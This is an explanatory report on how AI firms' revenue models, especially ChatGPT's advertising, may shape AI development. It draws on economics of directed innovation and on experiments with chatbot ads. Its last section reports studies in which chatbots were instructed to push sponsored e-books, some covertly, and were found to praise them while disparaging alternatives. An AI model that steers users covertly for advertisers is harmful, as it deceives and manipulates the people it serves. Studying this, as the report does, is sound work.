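# How business models that earn from attention, labour and dependency shape what AI becomes

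## What does the claim say, and how do AI companies earn money?

A revenue model sets out who pays a company, for what, and when. Companies that build large AI systems use several at once. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, sells subscriptions to individuals, licences to firms, and pay-per-use access to programmers. Since February 2026 it has also sold advertising space beside ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, sells mostly to businesses. Google and Meta fund much of their AI work from their advertising businesses, the largest in the world.

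Critics of the industry suspect that these arrangements also shape what AI becomes. They argue that companies will develop the uses of AI they can charge for, and that the rest will arrive late, in a weaker form or never. This argument, which this report calls the sorting claim, doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives. A manager who only wants to keep a laboratory solvent will still drop a project that has no paying customer, and after enough such decisions the technology will have developed in a way that nobody chose.

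The weak version of the claim is the truism that firms sell what people buy, and people mostly buy things that help them. The version worth arguing about adds that uses of AI that companies can sell displace uses that would help people more. Anyone who defends it has to identify the better use and show that it lost out because nobody would pay for it, rather than because it was technically difficult or people weren't interested.

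### Where the sorting could happen

Revenue could do its work at three stages, and evidence about one of them settles little about the others.

The earliest is research and funding. If the claim holds here, companies should give staff and computing power to projects with paying customers ahead of projects of equal or greater benefit that nobody can bill for. Steady spending on unprofitable work, even in years when money was short, would count against the claim. It would also count against the claim if one general model could handle both tax law and tutoring. A laboratory that trained such a model for its richest customers would also be building the tutor, so its choice of customer would matter less than it seems.

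A laboratory then trains the raw model by adjusting its behaviour, often using ratings from users or hired graders. Where those ratings track what earns money, such as approval or return visits, the model learns to produce it. Comparing companies would test the claim. If chatbots funded by advertising and chatbots funded by subscriptions flatter their users equally, the difference in revenue model doesn't explain the flattery, though some commercial pressure common to both might. It would also be evidence against the claim if a company withdrew a popular version of its model because it served people badly.

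The last stage is product defaults, such as whether a chatbot ends each reply with another question, whether it suggests a break, and how easily a user can move a chat history to a competitor. Defaults matter because most people don't change them. If companies regularly kept settings that their tests showed to help users but lower use, that would refute the claim at this stage, though a single case would not. Companies run these tests in private and publish few of the results.

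### Attention, labour and dependency

Advertisers buy attention. A newspaper or social network attracts people with something cheap or free, and advertisers pay to reach them. ChatGPT only partly fits this pattern. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) tells marketers that users arrive with clear goals and explain what matters to them and what limits they face. Advertisers on ChatGPT therefore pay to reach people who are making a decision. Two minutes of conversation about which accounting software to buy may be worth more than an evening of idle chat, so the time users spend is a poorer guide to revenue than it is for a video feed.

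AI companies' business involves labour in two ways. Their products compete with wages, because an employer who pays $40,000 a year to have a task done will consider software that does it acceptably for less. Those products also depend on work that people have already done, including books, code, pictures, forum answers and users' own conversations, much of which companies collected without paying anyone. Companies sometimes have to pay later. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a suit by authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Not every sale to a business is the sale of a substitute for workers, since some firms buy a chatbot to make their staff better at their jobs.

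A user or firm depends on a product when it would be expensive, painful or impractical to stop using it. People can come to depend on a product simply because it is good. Companies have a commercial interest in the switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time, data or skill by moving to a rival. The higher the switching cost, the more a company can earn from renewals and price rises that customers would otherwise have refused.

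An episode from November 2026 shows how such a price rise can look. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, quotes OpenAI's Tibo Sottiaux telling subscribers that a billing error had made the newest models too cheap, and that they would now reach their usage limits 40% faster on one model and 25% faster on the other. The monthly fee stayed the same but now bought about 29% less use of the first model and 20% less of the second. OpenAI was correcting a mistake, which needn't suggest bad intent, but the change shows that a subscription can become more expensive while the monthly fee stays the same. The share of subscribers who stay after such a change is one rough measure of how dependent they are.

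### An older argument about attention

Most of the thinking behind the sorting claim developed around media funded by advertising. It started with a 1971 essay by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon on the design of organisations. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A new information system relieves this shortage only if it takes in more information than it produces, leaving people with less to read. This standard is hard for a chatbot to meet, and a company that earns more the longer people use its chatbot has an incentive not to meet it.

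Dallas Smythe, a Canadian media scholar, argued in 1977 that commercial broadcasters sell their viewers' time to advertisers, sorted by age and income. He described programmes as a free lunch that kept viewers watching. He also called watching a kind of unpaid work, because viewers were teaching themselves what to buy. Graham Murdock, a British sociologist, objected a year later that the theory overlooked books, films and records, which audiences pay for directly. The same objection applies to any account of AI that considers only advertising, since AI laboratories' customers mostly pay them directly.

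Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, shared some of the worry. In their 1998 paper on the search engine, they wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google began selling advertisements two years later.

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff describes how Google found that its records of people's searches held more than it needed to improve search, and that it could use the surplus to predict who would click on what. Zuboff calls the resulting business surveillance capitalism, in which companies take human behaviour as free raw material, turn it into predictions and sell those. She adds that the surest way to predict behaviour is to steer it. The writer Cory Doctorow replied in 2020 that this account takes the advertising industry's boasts about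 persuasion too much at face value, and that monopoly explains more, because people stay when they have nowhere else to go. If Doctorow is right, the difficulty of leaving a chatbot for a competitor is more worrying than clever advertisements are.

### Six revenue models

A company's incentives depend on the details of how it charges, so the models need separating.

- Advertising: businesses pay to appear in front of users. They may pay for each view, each click or each resulting purchase. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* introduced payment per click, and by August bids for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases made up most campaigns.
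- Sales commission: a merchant hands over part of the price when a user buys through the assistant. The assistant's maker gains from a sale, and gains more from a sale by a merchant that pays a higher rate.
- Flat subscription: the user pays the same each month however much they use. Every answer costs computing power, so the most profitable subscriber is one who renews and seldom turns up.
- Pay per use: the customer pays for the quantity of text or computation that the model processes. Longer answers earn more, at least until the customer notices the bill.
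- Per-seat enterprise licence: a firm pays a fee for each employee with an account. A seller whose product lets the customer manage with half the staff loses half its own fees.
- Payment by result: the customer pays only when the system finishes a job. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has charged 99 cents for each query that its chatbot resolves. Much then hangs on who decides that a query counts as resolved.

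Companies mix these freely. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) prices ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan, at $8 a month. The plan also carries advertising, so OpenAI earns from its subscribers in two ways. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI offered Californian public agencies its enterprise product with no monthly fee per user and half off the price of usage. Under those terms, OpenAI's revenue depends on how much the agencies use the product rather than how many users they have.

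### The money at the end of 2026

Most published figures for the AI laboratories are annualised run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled to a full year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is well above what it has actually taken in. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts OpenAI's sales at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, and its July run rate at $40 billion. OpenAI has projected sales of about $35 billion for all of 2026.

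ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. Its run rate was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*, and OpenAI announced $1 billion on 31 August, less than 200 days after launch. It reached $2 billion in early November. On 3 December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that the business had reached a run rate of $3 billion on Cyber Monday, the online shopping day after Thanksgiving. That figure is one day's sales multiplied by 365, so OpenAI sold about $8 million of advertising on one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Friar warned the audience against overselling the figure and said the pace would take a while to become steady.

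The $2 billion figure is therefore the better one to compare with OpenAI's total revenue. Both are run rates, and the total was about $50 billion at the end of November, so advertising supplied about 4% of it. Advertising's share of actual sales is smaller. If the run rates rose in a straight line between reported figures, advertising would bring in somewhat less than $1 billion for all of 2026, under 3% of the projected $35 billion. Sacra estimates that more than half of OpenAI's revenue comes from business customers.

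OpenAI's revenue is hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies count differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that if a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI's annualized revenue in September was about $70 billion. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of advertising. Businesses supplied about four fifths of its revenue in late 2025, much of it through metered access to its models. When Anthropic's draft prospectus for a share offering leaked in October 2026, Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, highlighted its huge revenues, possibly slowing growth and huge commitments to buy computing power.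 A company that owes that much has less room to turn down a source of income.

Google and Meta are a different kind of business, and their 2024 annual accounts show its scale. Google's advertising sales were still growing in late 2026, though more slowly.

| Company | Advertising revenue | Total revenue | Share from advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 (run rates) | $2 billion | $50 billion | 4% |
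| Alphabet, Google's parent, 2024 | $265 billion | $350 billion | 76% |
| Meta, 2024 | $161 billion | $165 billion | 98% |

At its November rate, ChatGPT would sell as much advertising in a year as Google sold in three days of 2024. AI laboratories get little of their money from advertising, and anyone who uses it as the main explanation for how today's chatbots behave has to account for that.

Still, companies respond to the revenue they expect as well as the revenue they already have. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total run rate barely moved between September and the end of November, leaving it nearly 20% short of the company's own projections. Advertising revenue, by contrast, had doubled between the end of August and early November. It also has plenty of room to grow. About 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2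 billion weekly users pay for a subscription. Spread over all of those users, $2 billion of advertising comes to less than $2 per user each year, while a Go subscriber pays $96. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* describes an advertising operation that had at times looked like an afterthought but then released many new tools for advertisers within a few months.

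On 3 December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo that bears directly on the first stage of the sorting claim. He wrote that as OpenAI prepares to list its shares in 2027, it will measure success chiefly by "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report, adds that Brockman asked all employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before taking it forward, and to plan most projects over about six months. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI will sometimes "build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before it can offer the capability to everyone.

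This is about as direct a statement of revenue-led selection as a company is likely to make, though it describes what OpenAI intends and cannot show which projects will lose out. Brockman also made exceptions. The free and cheap plans will stay, and staff should resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). OpenAI will invest most consistently in general reasoning models, which could serve both paying and non-paying uses. Long-term work such as drug development will also continue, even though discounting lowers the present value of distant revenue. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 of revenue expected in six months is worth about $95 today, while $100 from a medicine that takes ten years to reach patients is worth about $39.

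## Why would profit favour the wrong technologies?

Brockman's memo has a respectable defence in economics. People pay for what they value, so a product's sales are a fair guide to how much it helps. Someone who keeps renewing a $20 subscription presumably gets at least $20 of help a month, and knows their own needs better than an official or a critic does. Governments that have tried to pick winning technologies have often picked badly. If all this is right, a laboratory that pursues revenue is doing what its users want and needs no correction.

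Sales are only a rough guide to how much good a product does. Acemoglu notes in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that in the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that supplements work. Antibiotics are mostly cheap, so their makers' value capture, meaning the share of the benefit they collect as revenue, is small. People who buy supplements may also be mistaken about what they are getting. Sales figures also leave out effects on people outside the sale, such as those who don't catch an infection because someone else took antibiotics.

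Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts much of the standard defence. He thinks competing firms and scientists are better than governments at trying out new methods. But he argues that their choices can still favour the wrong technologies, for reasons an outsider could measure without guessing which invention will succeed.

### Where the scientists go

The argument is part of the theory of directed technical change, which is about why innovators improve some technologies and neglect others. The idea goes back to John Hicks, who suggested in 1932 that inventors look for ways to save on whatever has become expensive, such as labour.

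Acemoglu imagines two technologies that can partly replace each other, and a fixed number of scientists. For example, technology 1 could be an AI tutor and technology 2 an AI shopping assistant, with users paying for both directly. A scientist who invents something new for either product becomes the only seller of that invention. Imitators could make the same thing less efficiently, which limits the price the inventor can charge, and the limit may be higher in one field than in the other. Each scientist works wherever the profit is larger. As scientists move into shopping assistants, shopping help becomes plentiful and its price falls, until the next scientist would earn the same in either field. The market mix is the mix of technologies at that point.

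He compares it with the choice of a planner who can move the same scientists between fields but cannot change prices or tax harms. Suppose users spend $100 million a year on each product. Leaving harms to others aside, the planner gains equally from making either one 1% better, because spending on the two is equal. To this extent the standard defence is correct that sales measure value. But inventors collect profits, which are only part of sales. If they keep 38 cents of each dollar spent on shopping inventions and 17 cents of each dollar on tutoring inventions, too many will work on shopping.

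The size of the error is:

n(SP) / n(EQ) = [ (μ2/μ1)^-1 × (1+μ2)/(1+μ1) × (1−τ2)/(1−τ1) ]^(σ/(1−δσ))

Here n is how far technology 2 has advanced relative to technology 1, SP marks the social planner's choice, and EQ the market's equilibrium. A result of 1 means the market produces the best mix. A result of 0.5 means the best mix has half as much of technology 2, relative to technology 1, as the market produces.

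- μ (mu) is the markup, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of one more unit, as a fraction of that cost. A μ of 0.6 means a price 60% above cost.
- τ (tau) is the externality, a harm to others that the price does not reflect. A τ of 0.2 means that such harm cancels a fifth of what an improvement adds. Benefits to others make τ negative.
- σ (sigma) is substitutability. It measures how readily producers switch between the two kinds of labour that work with the two technologies when relative wages change.
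- δ (delta) is path dependence, the degree to which past advances in a field make the next advance in the same field easier.

Profit as a share of price is μ/(1+μ). The two markup terms together equal this share for technology 1 divided by the same share for technology 2.

Suppose the tutor has a markup of 0.2 and the shopping assistant a markup of 0.6, with no externalities, σ = 2 and δ = 0. The profit shares are 16.7% and 37.5%. Their ratio is 0.44, and raising it to the exponent of 2 gives about 0.20. This means the planner would develop shopping assistants, relative to tutors, a fifth as far as the market does. If the market developed shopping assistants five times as far as tutors, the planner would develop them equally. An externality of τ2 = 0.2 lowers the result to about 0.13. With δ = 0.2 and no externality, the exponent rises to 3.3 and the result falls to about 0.07. These numbers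 are illustrative, and nobody has measured their equivalents for AI products.

Much of the bias toward the wrong technology comes from the exponent. When the two products are close substitutes, the price of shopping help falls slowly as more scientists work on it, so little discourages the next scientist from joining them. Path dependence adds to the bias by favouring whichever technology is already ahead. If δσ exceeds 1, the market ends up improving only one of the technologies.

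In this model, scientists who pursued sales instead of profit would make no markup error, so OpenAI's target of "time-discounted revenue" is better than profit would be. But it still ignores harm to others, and it works only if the people who pay are the people who benefit.

### Evidence that research follows money

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Acemoglu reviews a 2004 study by Amy Finkelstein of policies that made certain vaccines more profitable, for example by having Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pay the full cost of flu shots. Clinical trials of the affected vaccines became 2.5 times as likely. In another 2004 study, Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the baby boomers to predict demand for different drugs, and found that a 1% larger market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

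Those studies concern the size of the market. On markups, Acemoglu knew of only one relevant paper, by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams in 2015. American patents run for a fixed term, which favours treatments that companies can test quickly. A trial of a late-stage cancer treatment takes less time than a prevention trial to show whether patients live longer, so it leaves more years of patent-protected sales. Budish, Roin and Williams found that research leaned heavily towards late-stage treatment.

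This evidence supports the earliest stage of the sorting claim, when companies choose what to research, though it comes from drugs rather than software. It doesn't show that choosing research for profit is bad. Companies ran more vaccine trials because somebody changed who would pay, and those extra trials were presumably good.

### Three estimates of the error

Acemoglu applied the formula to industrial automation, health care and energy. In each case he estimated σ and δ from how patents or scientific articles responded to an outside force that changed demand for one kind of technology. He took the externalities and markups from other data. The table gives his main results, using five-year periods.

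| Field | Source of the error | σ | δ | Best mix ÷ market mix | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation v. other technologies | Externality of 0.07 | 1.69 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 1% |
| Curing v. preventing disease | Markups of 1.70 and 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 6% |
| Fossil-fuel v. clean energy | Externality of 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 3% |

For automation, the outside force was ageing, which leaves fewer people to do manual work. Across 66 countries between 1986 and 2015, faster ageing was associated with a shift towards automation patents. People who lose a job lose roughly 15% of their wages, and their employers ignore that loss. With that loss counted as the externality, the best ratio of automation to other technology is 18% below the market's. If only half of workers would lose that much, the gap shrinks to 9%. Other ways of running the regression give much larger gaps,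 up to 66%.

The health-care estimate is the only one of the three that tests the markup argument, because Acemoglu assumed equal markups in the other two. He sorted listed American companies into those that mostly prevent or diagnose disease and those that mostly treat it. The treatment companies charged 170% above cost, while the others charged 46% above cost. One of his examples is Yervoy, a melanoma drug that went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses and extends life by about four months.

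As a check, Acemoglu compared the healthy years of life that a dollar buys instead of using markups. A dollar spent on prevention bought about 60% more, which implies a ratio of 0.58 and a welfare loss of 17% to 18%. This welfare loss is larger than in his markup-based estimate, but the distortion of technology is smaller, because 0.58 is closer to 1 than 0.43 is. Acemoglu describes the distortion as even larger.

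For energy, he followed the car patents of 3,412 firms as fuel prices changed. He priced a ton of carbon dioxide at $185 and counted only the 14% of the damage that falls on the United States. Counting the whole world's damage raises the externality to 0.94, and the planner would then stop almost all work on fossil-fuel technology.

Acemoglu calls the results suggestive and asks for "ample caution", which is warranted. He estimated σ and δ for health care by comparing research on 279 diseases, which isn't the same as measuring how easily prevention replaces cure. The 6% loss is a share of health care spending, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1% for automation.

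The markups are also disputed. Acemoglu followed a method from a 2020 article by Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, who reported that the average American markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that the code behind that result dropped 27% of the observations, a step not described in the article. With those observations restored and finance and insurance excluded, the average rises only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35%. Acemoglu's estimate could survive this because it uses the gap between two groups of firms, not the trend. But part of the dispute is about which drug companies to count, and drug companies are central to his treatment group. His alternative markups, taken from company accounts, are 135% and 51%, which give about 0.53 when used in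 the formula.

### Do high markups attract too much research?

*Variable Markups, Incomplete Pass-Throughs, and R&D Misallocation* (Adhami, Brouillette and Rockall, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about markups. It looks at firms that do research to lower their own costs. A firm with a high markup sells less than it would if it charged only what its product cost to make. Suppose it sells 100 units but would sell 200 at cost. A discovery that saves $1 a unit is then worth about $100 to the firm, but would be worth about $200 to society if the firm produced at the larger scale. On this reasoning, the firms with the highest markups do too little research. Using data on French firms from 2009 to 2019, Adhami and colleagues estimate that subsidies to undo the effect of markups on output would raise long-run growth by 0.92 percentage points, even with no extra researchers.

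The two results concern different kinds of innovation. In Acemoglu's model, scientists invent new things, and the markup is their whole reward. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) shows that a company that improves a product it already sells gets the cost saving on its current output, but forgoes the markup on the extra output that the improvement makes possible. AI laboratories do both kinds of work. Acemoglu's argument applies when a laboratory chooses between building a tutor and a shopping assistant, but much less when its engineers are making an existing chatbot cheaper to run.

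The source of a high markup also matters. *Good Rents versus Bad Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes firms that charge more because they made a big leap in quality, which other firms can learn from, from firms that produce more cheaply than their rivals. The planner in the paper's model wants more research at the first kind of firm but not at the second. *Firm markups and the economic value of innovation* (Martin, Solorzano Mosquera and colleagues, 2025) examined about 17,000 European and American firms with patents and found that innovations by high-markup firms were worth more, both to those firms and to others. A high margin on an AI product may therefore reflect a real advance, but other firms learn nothing from a margin that a company earns because its customers can't easily leave.

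Okumura estimates that research by patenting firms returns 6.24 times as much to society as to the firm, once the knowledge that spills over to others is counted. If that is even roughly right, too little research of all kinds may harm people more than a poor mix of it does, which is another reason not to overstate the importance of research's direction. Acemoglu agrees that this is a fair objection and replies that the sizes of the two problems have to be measured.

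### From the model to a chatbot

In Acemoglu's model, the person who uses a product also pays for it. When advertisers pay instead, the user's price is zero, and the closest equivalent to a markup is the advertising income from a conversation minus the cost of providing it. Suppose each conversation costs one cent. If a question about mortgages brings in four cents from advertisers and a question about a parent's death brings in nothing, the company has more reason to improve its answers about mortgages.

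A more basic problem than the margin is that spending here measures what advertisers gain, whereas the planner in the model could treat it as a measure of what users gain. The bereaved user may have valued that conversation at $50, but none of that value appears in the company's accounts unless they later subscribe.

Economists have studied the same problem in television. Anderson and Coate found in *Market Provision of Public Goods* (2005) that a market funded by advertising may supply too many or too few types of programme, depending on how the benefits to viewers compare with those to advertisers. For some values of these benefits, the market comes close to the best outcome. Another version of their paper, *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (1999), adds that the programmes may be of the wrong type, and that letting broadcasters charge viewers can make matters worse. So the theory does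 not support a general case against advertising. For a chatbot, the benefits to users and advertisers are probably closest when the user wants to buy something, because a good purchase serves both.

That holds only if users judge the advertisements correctly. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, model a platform on which some users think digital advertisements are more informative than they are. Those users buy too much, which raises the price for everyone, so users who judge the advertisements correctly lose too. In their model, competition doesn't prevent these losses, because this kind of advertising weakens competition between sellers and between platforms. If users make the same mistake with a chatbot, its advertisers' sales will overstate how much the chatbot has helped users.

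AI assistants may have externalities of their own. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) sets out a model in which relying on an assistant erodes people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Users care somewhat about keeping that ability, but society cares more, since others benefit from people who can diagnose a new fault. Users therefore rely on the assistant more than is best for society. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, and in the same model moderate use can benefit both users and society. In Acemoglu's terms, an assistant that erodes skill has a positive τ and a tutor that builds it may have a negative one, but no one has reliably measured either. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a related argument about work, in which firms automate beyond the social optimum and the excess grows as AI improves.

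Two of Acemoglu's assumptions fit AI badly. He assumes that each scientist improves only one of the two technologies, but a better general model improves both, so his argument applies best to work that is specific to one product. He also assumes that the number of scientists is fixed, so one technology can gain scientists only if the other loses them. Suppose instead that a laboratory has 100 researchers, split evenly between shopping and tutoring, and that profits from shopping pay for 200 more, of whom 190 work on shopping. Tutoring's share of the staff falls from half to a fifth, but its number of researchers rises from 50 to 60. Shopping displaces tutoring in the sense of the sorting claim only if the two compete for something scarce, which can be computing power when chips are in short supply.

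Path dependence, on the other hand, may be stronger than Acemoglu allows, because customers as well as scientists can create it. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), firms either automate work with generative AI or organise teams that use it, and each team a firm rebuilds enlarges the market for further teams. If the share of firms already working that way is above a certain threshold, the best policy is to rebuild more teams. Below the threshold, it is to carry on automating. The threshold rises with the cost of rebuilding, so a change of direction that would be worth making early may not be worth making later.

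A rival explanation is prestige rather than revenue. Acemoglu suspects that AI researchers have favoured automation partly because their field admires machines that match people at a task, an ambition that goes back to the 1950s. He leaves this out of his formula because it is hard to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes changing what the field rewards, with benchmarks that score how much better people do when they work with a model. If prestige steers researchers, they would build the same machines even if their laboratory replaced all its advertising with subscriptions.

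## Can advertising bend a chatbot's advice without users noticing?

ChatGPT's advertisements appear in labelled boxes below its answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the first trial in February, OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It calls this commitment answer independence. Ads that followed this rule could still change what people buy, but they would not corrupt ChatGPT's advice.

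The rule matters more for a chatbot than for a search engine. Search users can scroll past the sponsored links to the ordinary ones. A chatbot picks which products to mention and describes them itself, so a user who gets a slanted recommendation has no neutral one to compare it with.

### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to renovate a small kitchen cheaply. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the process then runs roughly like this:

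1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, such as "budget kitchen cabinets", and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. It retrieves ads whose numbers are close to those of the conversation. The search is approximate, which makes it fast.
3. A language model trained for the job interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
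4. Further checks cover eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates.
5. An auction, and not the language model, settles which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
6. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
7. The ad appears below the answer, under a neutral introduction that a different model has written.

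The third step uses a language model because people rarely state everything in one message. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the model as interpreting what a user wants over several turns. For example, a user may have mentioned the size of their kitchen ten minutes before asking about cabinets.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Say a hardware chain bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.3, for a score of 1.5, and a cabinet maker bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, for a score of 2.4. The cabinet maker wins with the lower bid and pays about $1.88 a click, the bid at which its score would match the chain's. The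 weighting gives OpenAI a reason to show ads that suit the conversation, though a big enough bid can still make up for a poor match.

The ad services, their models and their code are separate from the system that writes the answer, so ChatGPT can reply even when the ad system is slow or broken. The ad system uses the conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats. OpenAI's description does not mention sending the chosen ad back to the model that answers. Asad Awan of OpenAI told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

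Outsiders mostly have to take it on trust that ads don't influence a chatbot's advice. Advertisers might otherwise notice odd patterns, but Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, explains that they can't see the queries that OpenAI's system writes and that OpenAI has no plans to report on individual prompts. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents advertisers from knowing which conversations their ads appeared beside. A researcher could still ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and compare how often the answers recommend advertisers. That would show a difference between the two kinds of account, but it would miss a slant built into the model that serves both.

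### Advertisements inside the answer

A company could put the promotion in the answer itself. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested this on 179 people with a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies. Even when the replies carried a disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Participants found replies with undisclosed ads more credible and helpful than ordinary replies, but they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when the ads were disclosed. A company that went by user ratings alone would therefore have a reason to leave the disclosure out.

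Very few participants clicked on the disclosure. Several asked the chatbot about the ads instead, which meant relying on the seller's own system for an honest account of them.

When asked about ads in chatbot responses, 65% of the 48 people surveyed for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) called them unacceptable, and only two people (4%) called them acceptable. The sample is tiny, but the two results together suggest that users' objections would do little to restrain a company whose ads they failed to notice.

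### An experiment with e-books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose, whereas the 2024 experiment measured what they thought of the chatbot. In January and February 2026, the researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, priced between $2.99 and $10. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so a sponsored book was on average as good as the others, and people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

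Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). Whenever the model searched the catalogue it received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. The chat groups differed in how the sponsored books were promoted:

- Chat placement: the sponsored book came first in a row of suggestions, with its ordinary description.
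- Persuasion: the researchers instructed the model to nudge people towards the sponsored books.
- Persuasion with labels: the model had the same aim, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label marked each one.
- Concealed persuasion: the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Group | Picked a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
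|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% choosing a sponsored book could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share by 34.4 points over chat placement, winning over nearly half of the 73.2% who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly from one another, so the effect was not specific to one company's product.

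Salvi and colleagues stress that persuasion nearly tripled the rate seen under search placement. That comparison probably overstates the chatbot's advantage over search ads, because search placement barely worked in this experiment. Its 22.4% rate is statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance, and a search ad that did attract buyers would narrow the gap. Chat placement is the fairer baseline because only the model's instructions changed, and persuasion still more than doubled the rate seen there.

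Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero. Most failures came from people who suspected nothing, as only 22.3% of the persuasion group reported any bias. Those who did were right about the books 80% of the time. When the persuasion was concealed, 14.6% reported bias.

### Why the labels did so little

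The labels and warning lowered sponsored picks by 5.7 points, which the experiment could not distinguish from chance. Labels may still help, since the published margins of error suggest that the true effect could be anything from a cut of about 12 points to a very slight increase. The two groups were also recruited separately, and the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. But even a 12-point cut would leave sponsored picks at about 49%, far above the rate expected by chance.

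Detection also stayed low, at 35.1% among people shown the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. A label marks a book as sponsored without showing how the chatbot favoured it, for example by praising it for three sentences and covering its rival in one.

A more direct warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on chatbots that argued for an opinion. Some participants were told only that they were talking to an AI. Others read that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and would use facts, evidence and expert views to do so, and a banner in the chat window reminded them of the instruction. Telling people about the intent reduced persuasion. The labelled group in the e-book experiment had also read a warning about the chatbot, so the wording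 can't fully explain the different results. People may resist being swayed on their opinions more than on which novel to read.

The models' methods help to explain why so few people noticed. The models rarely made things up. In the persuasion group, they used superlatives or emotional language in almost every description of a sponsored book, and they tailored their pitch to the reader far more often for sponsored books than for others. They also presented unsponsored books less favourably. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

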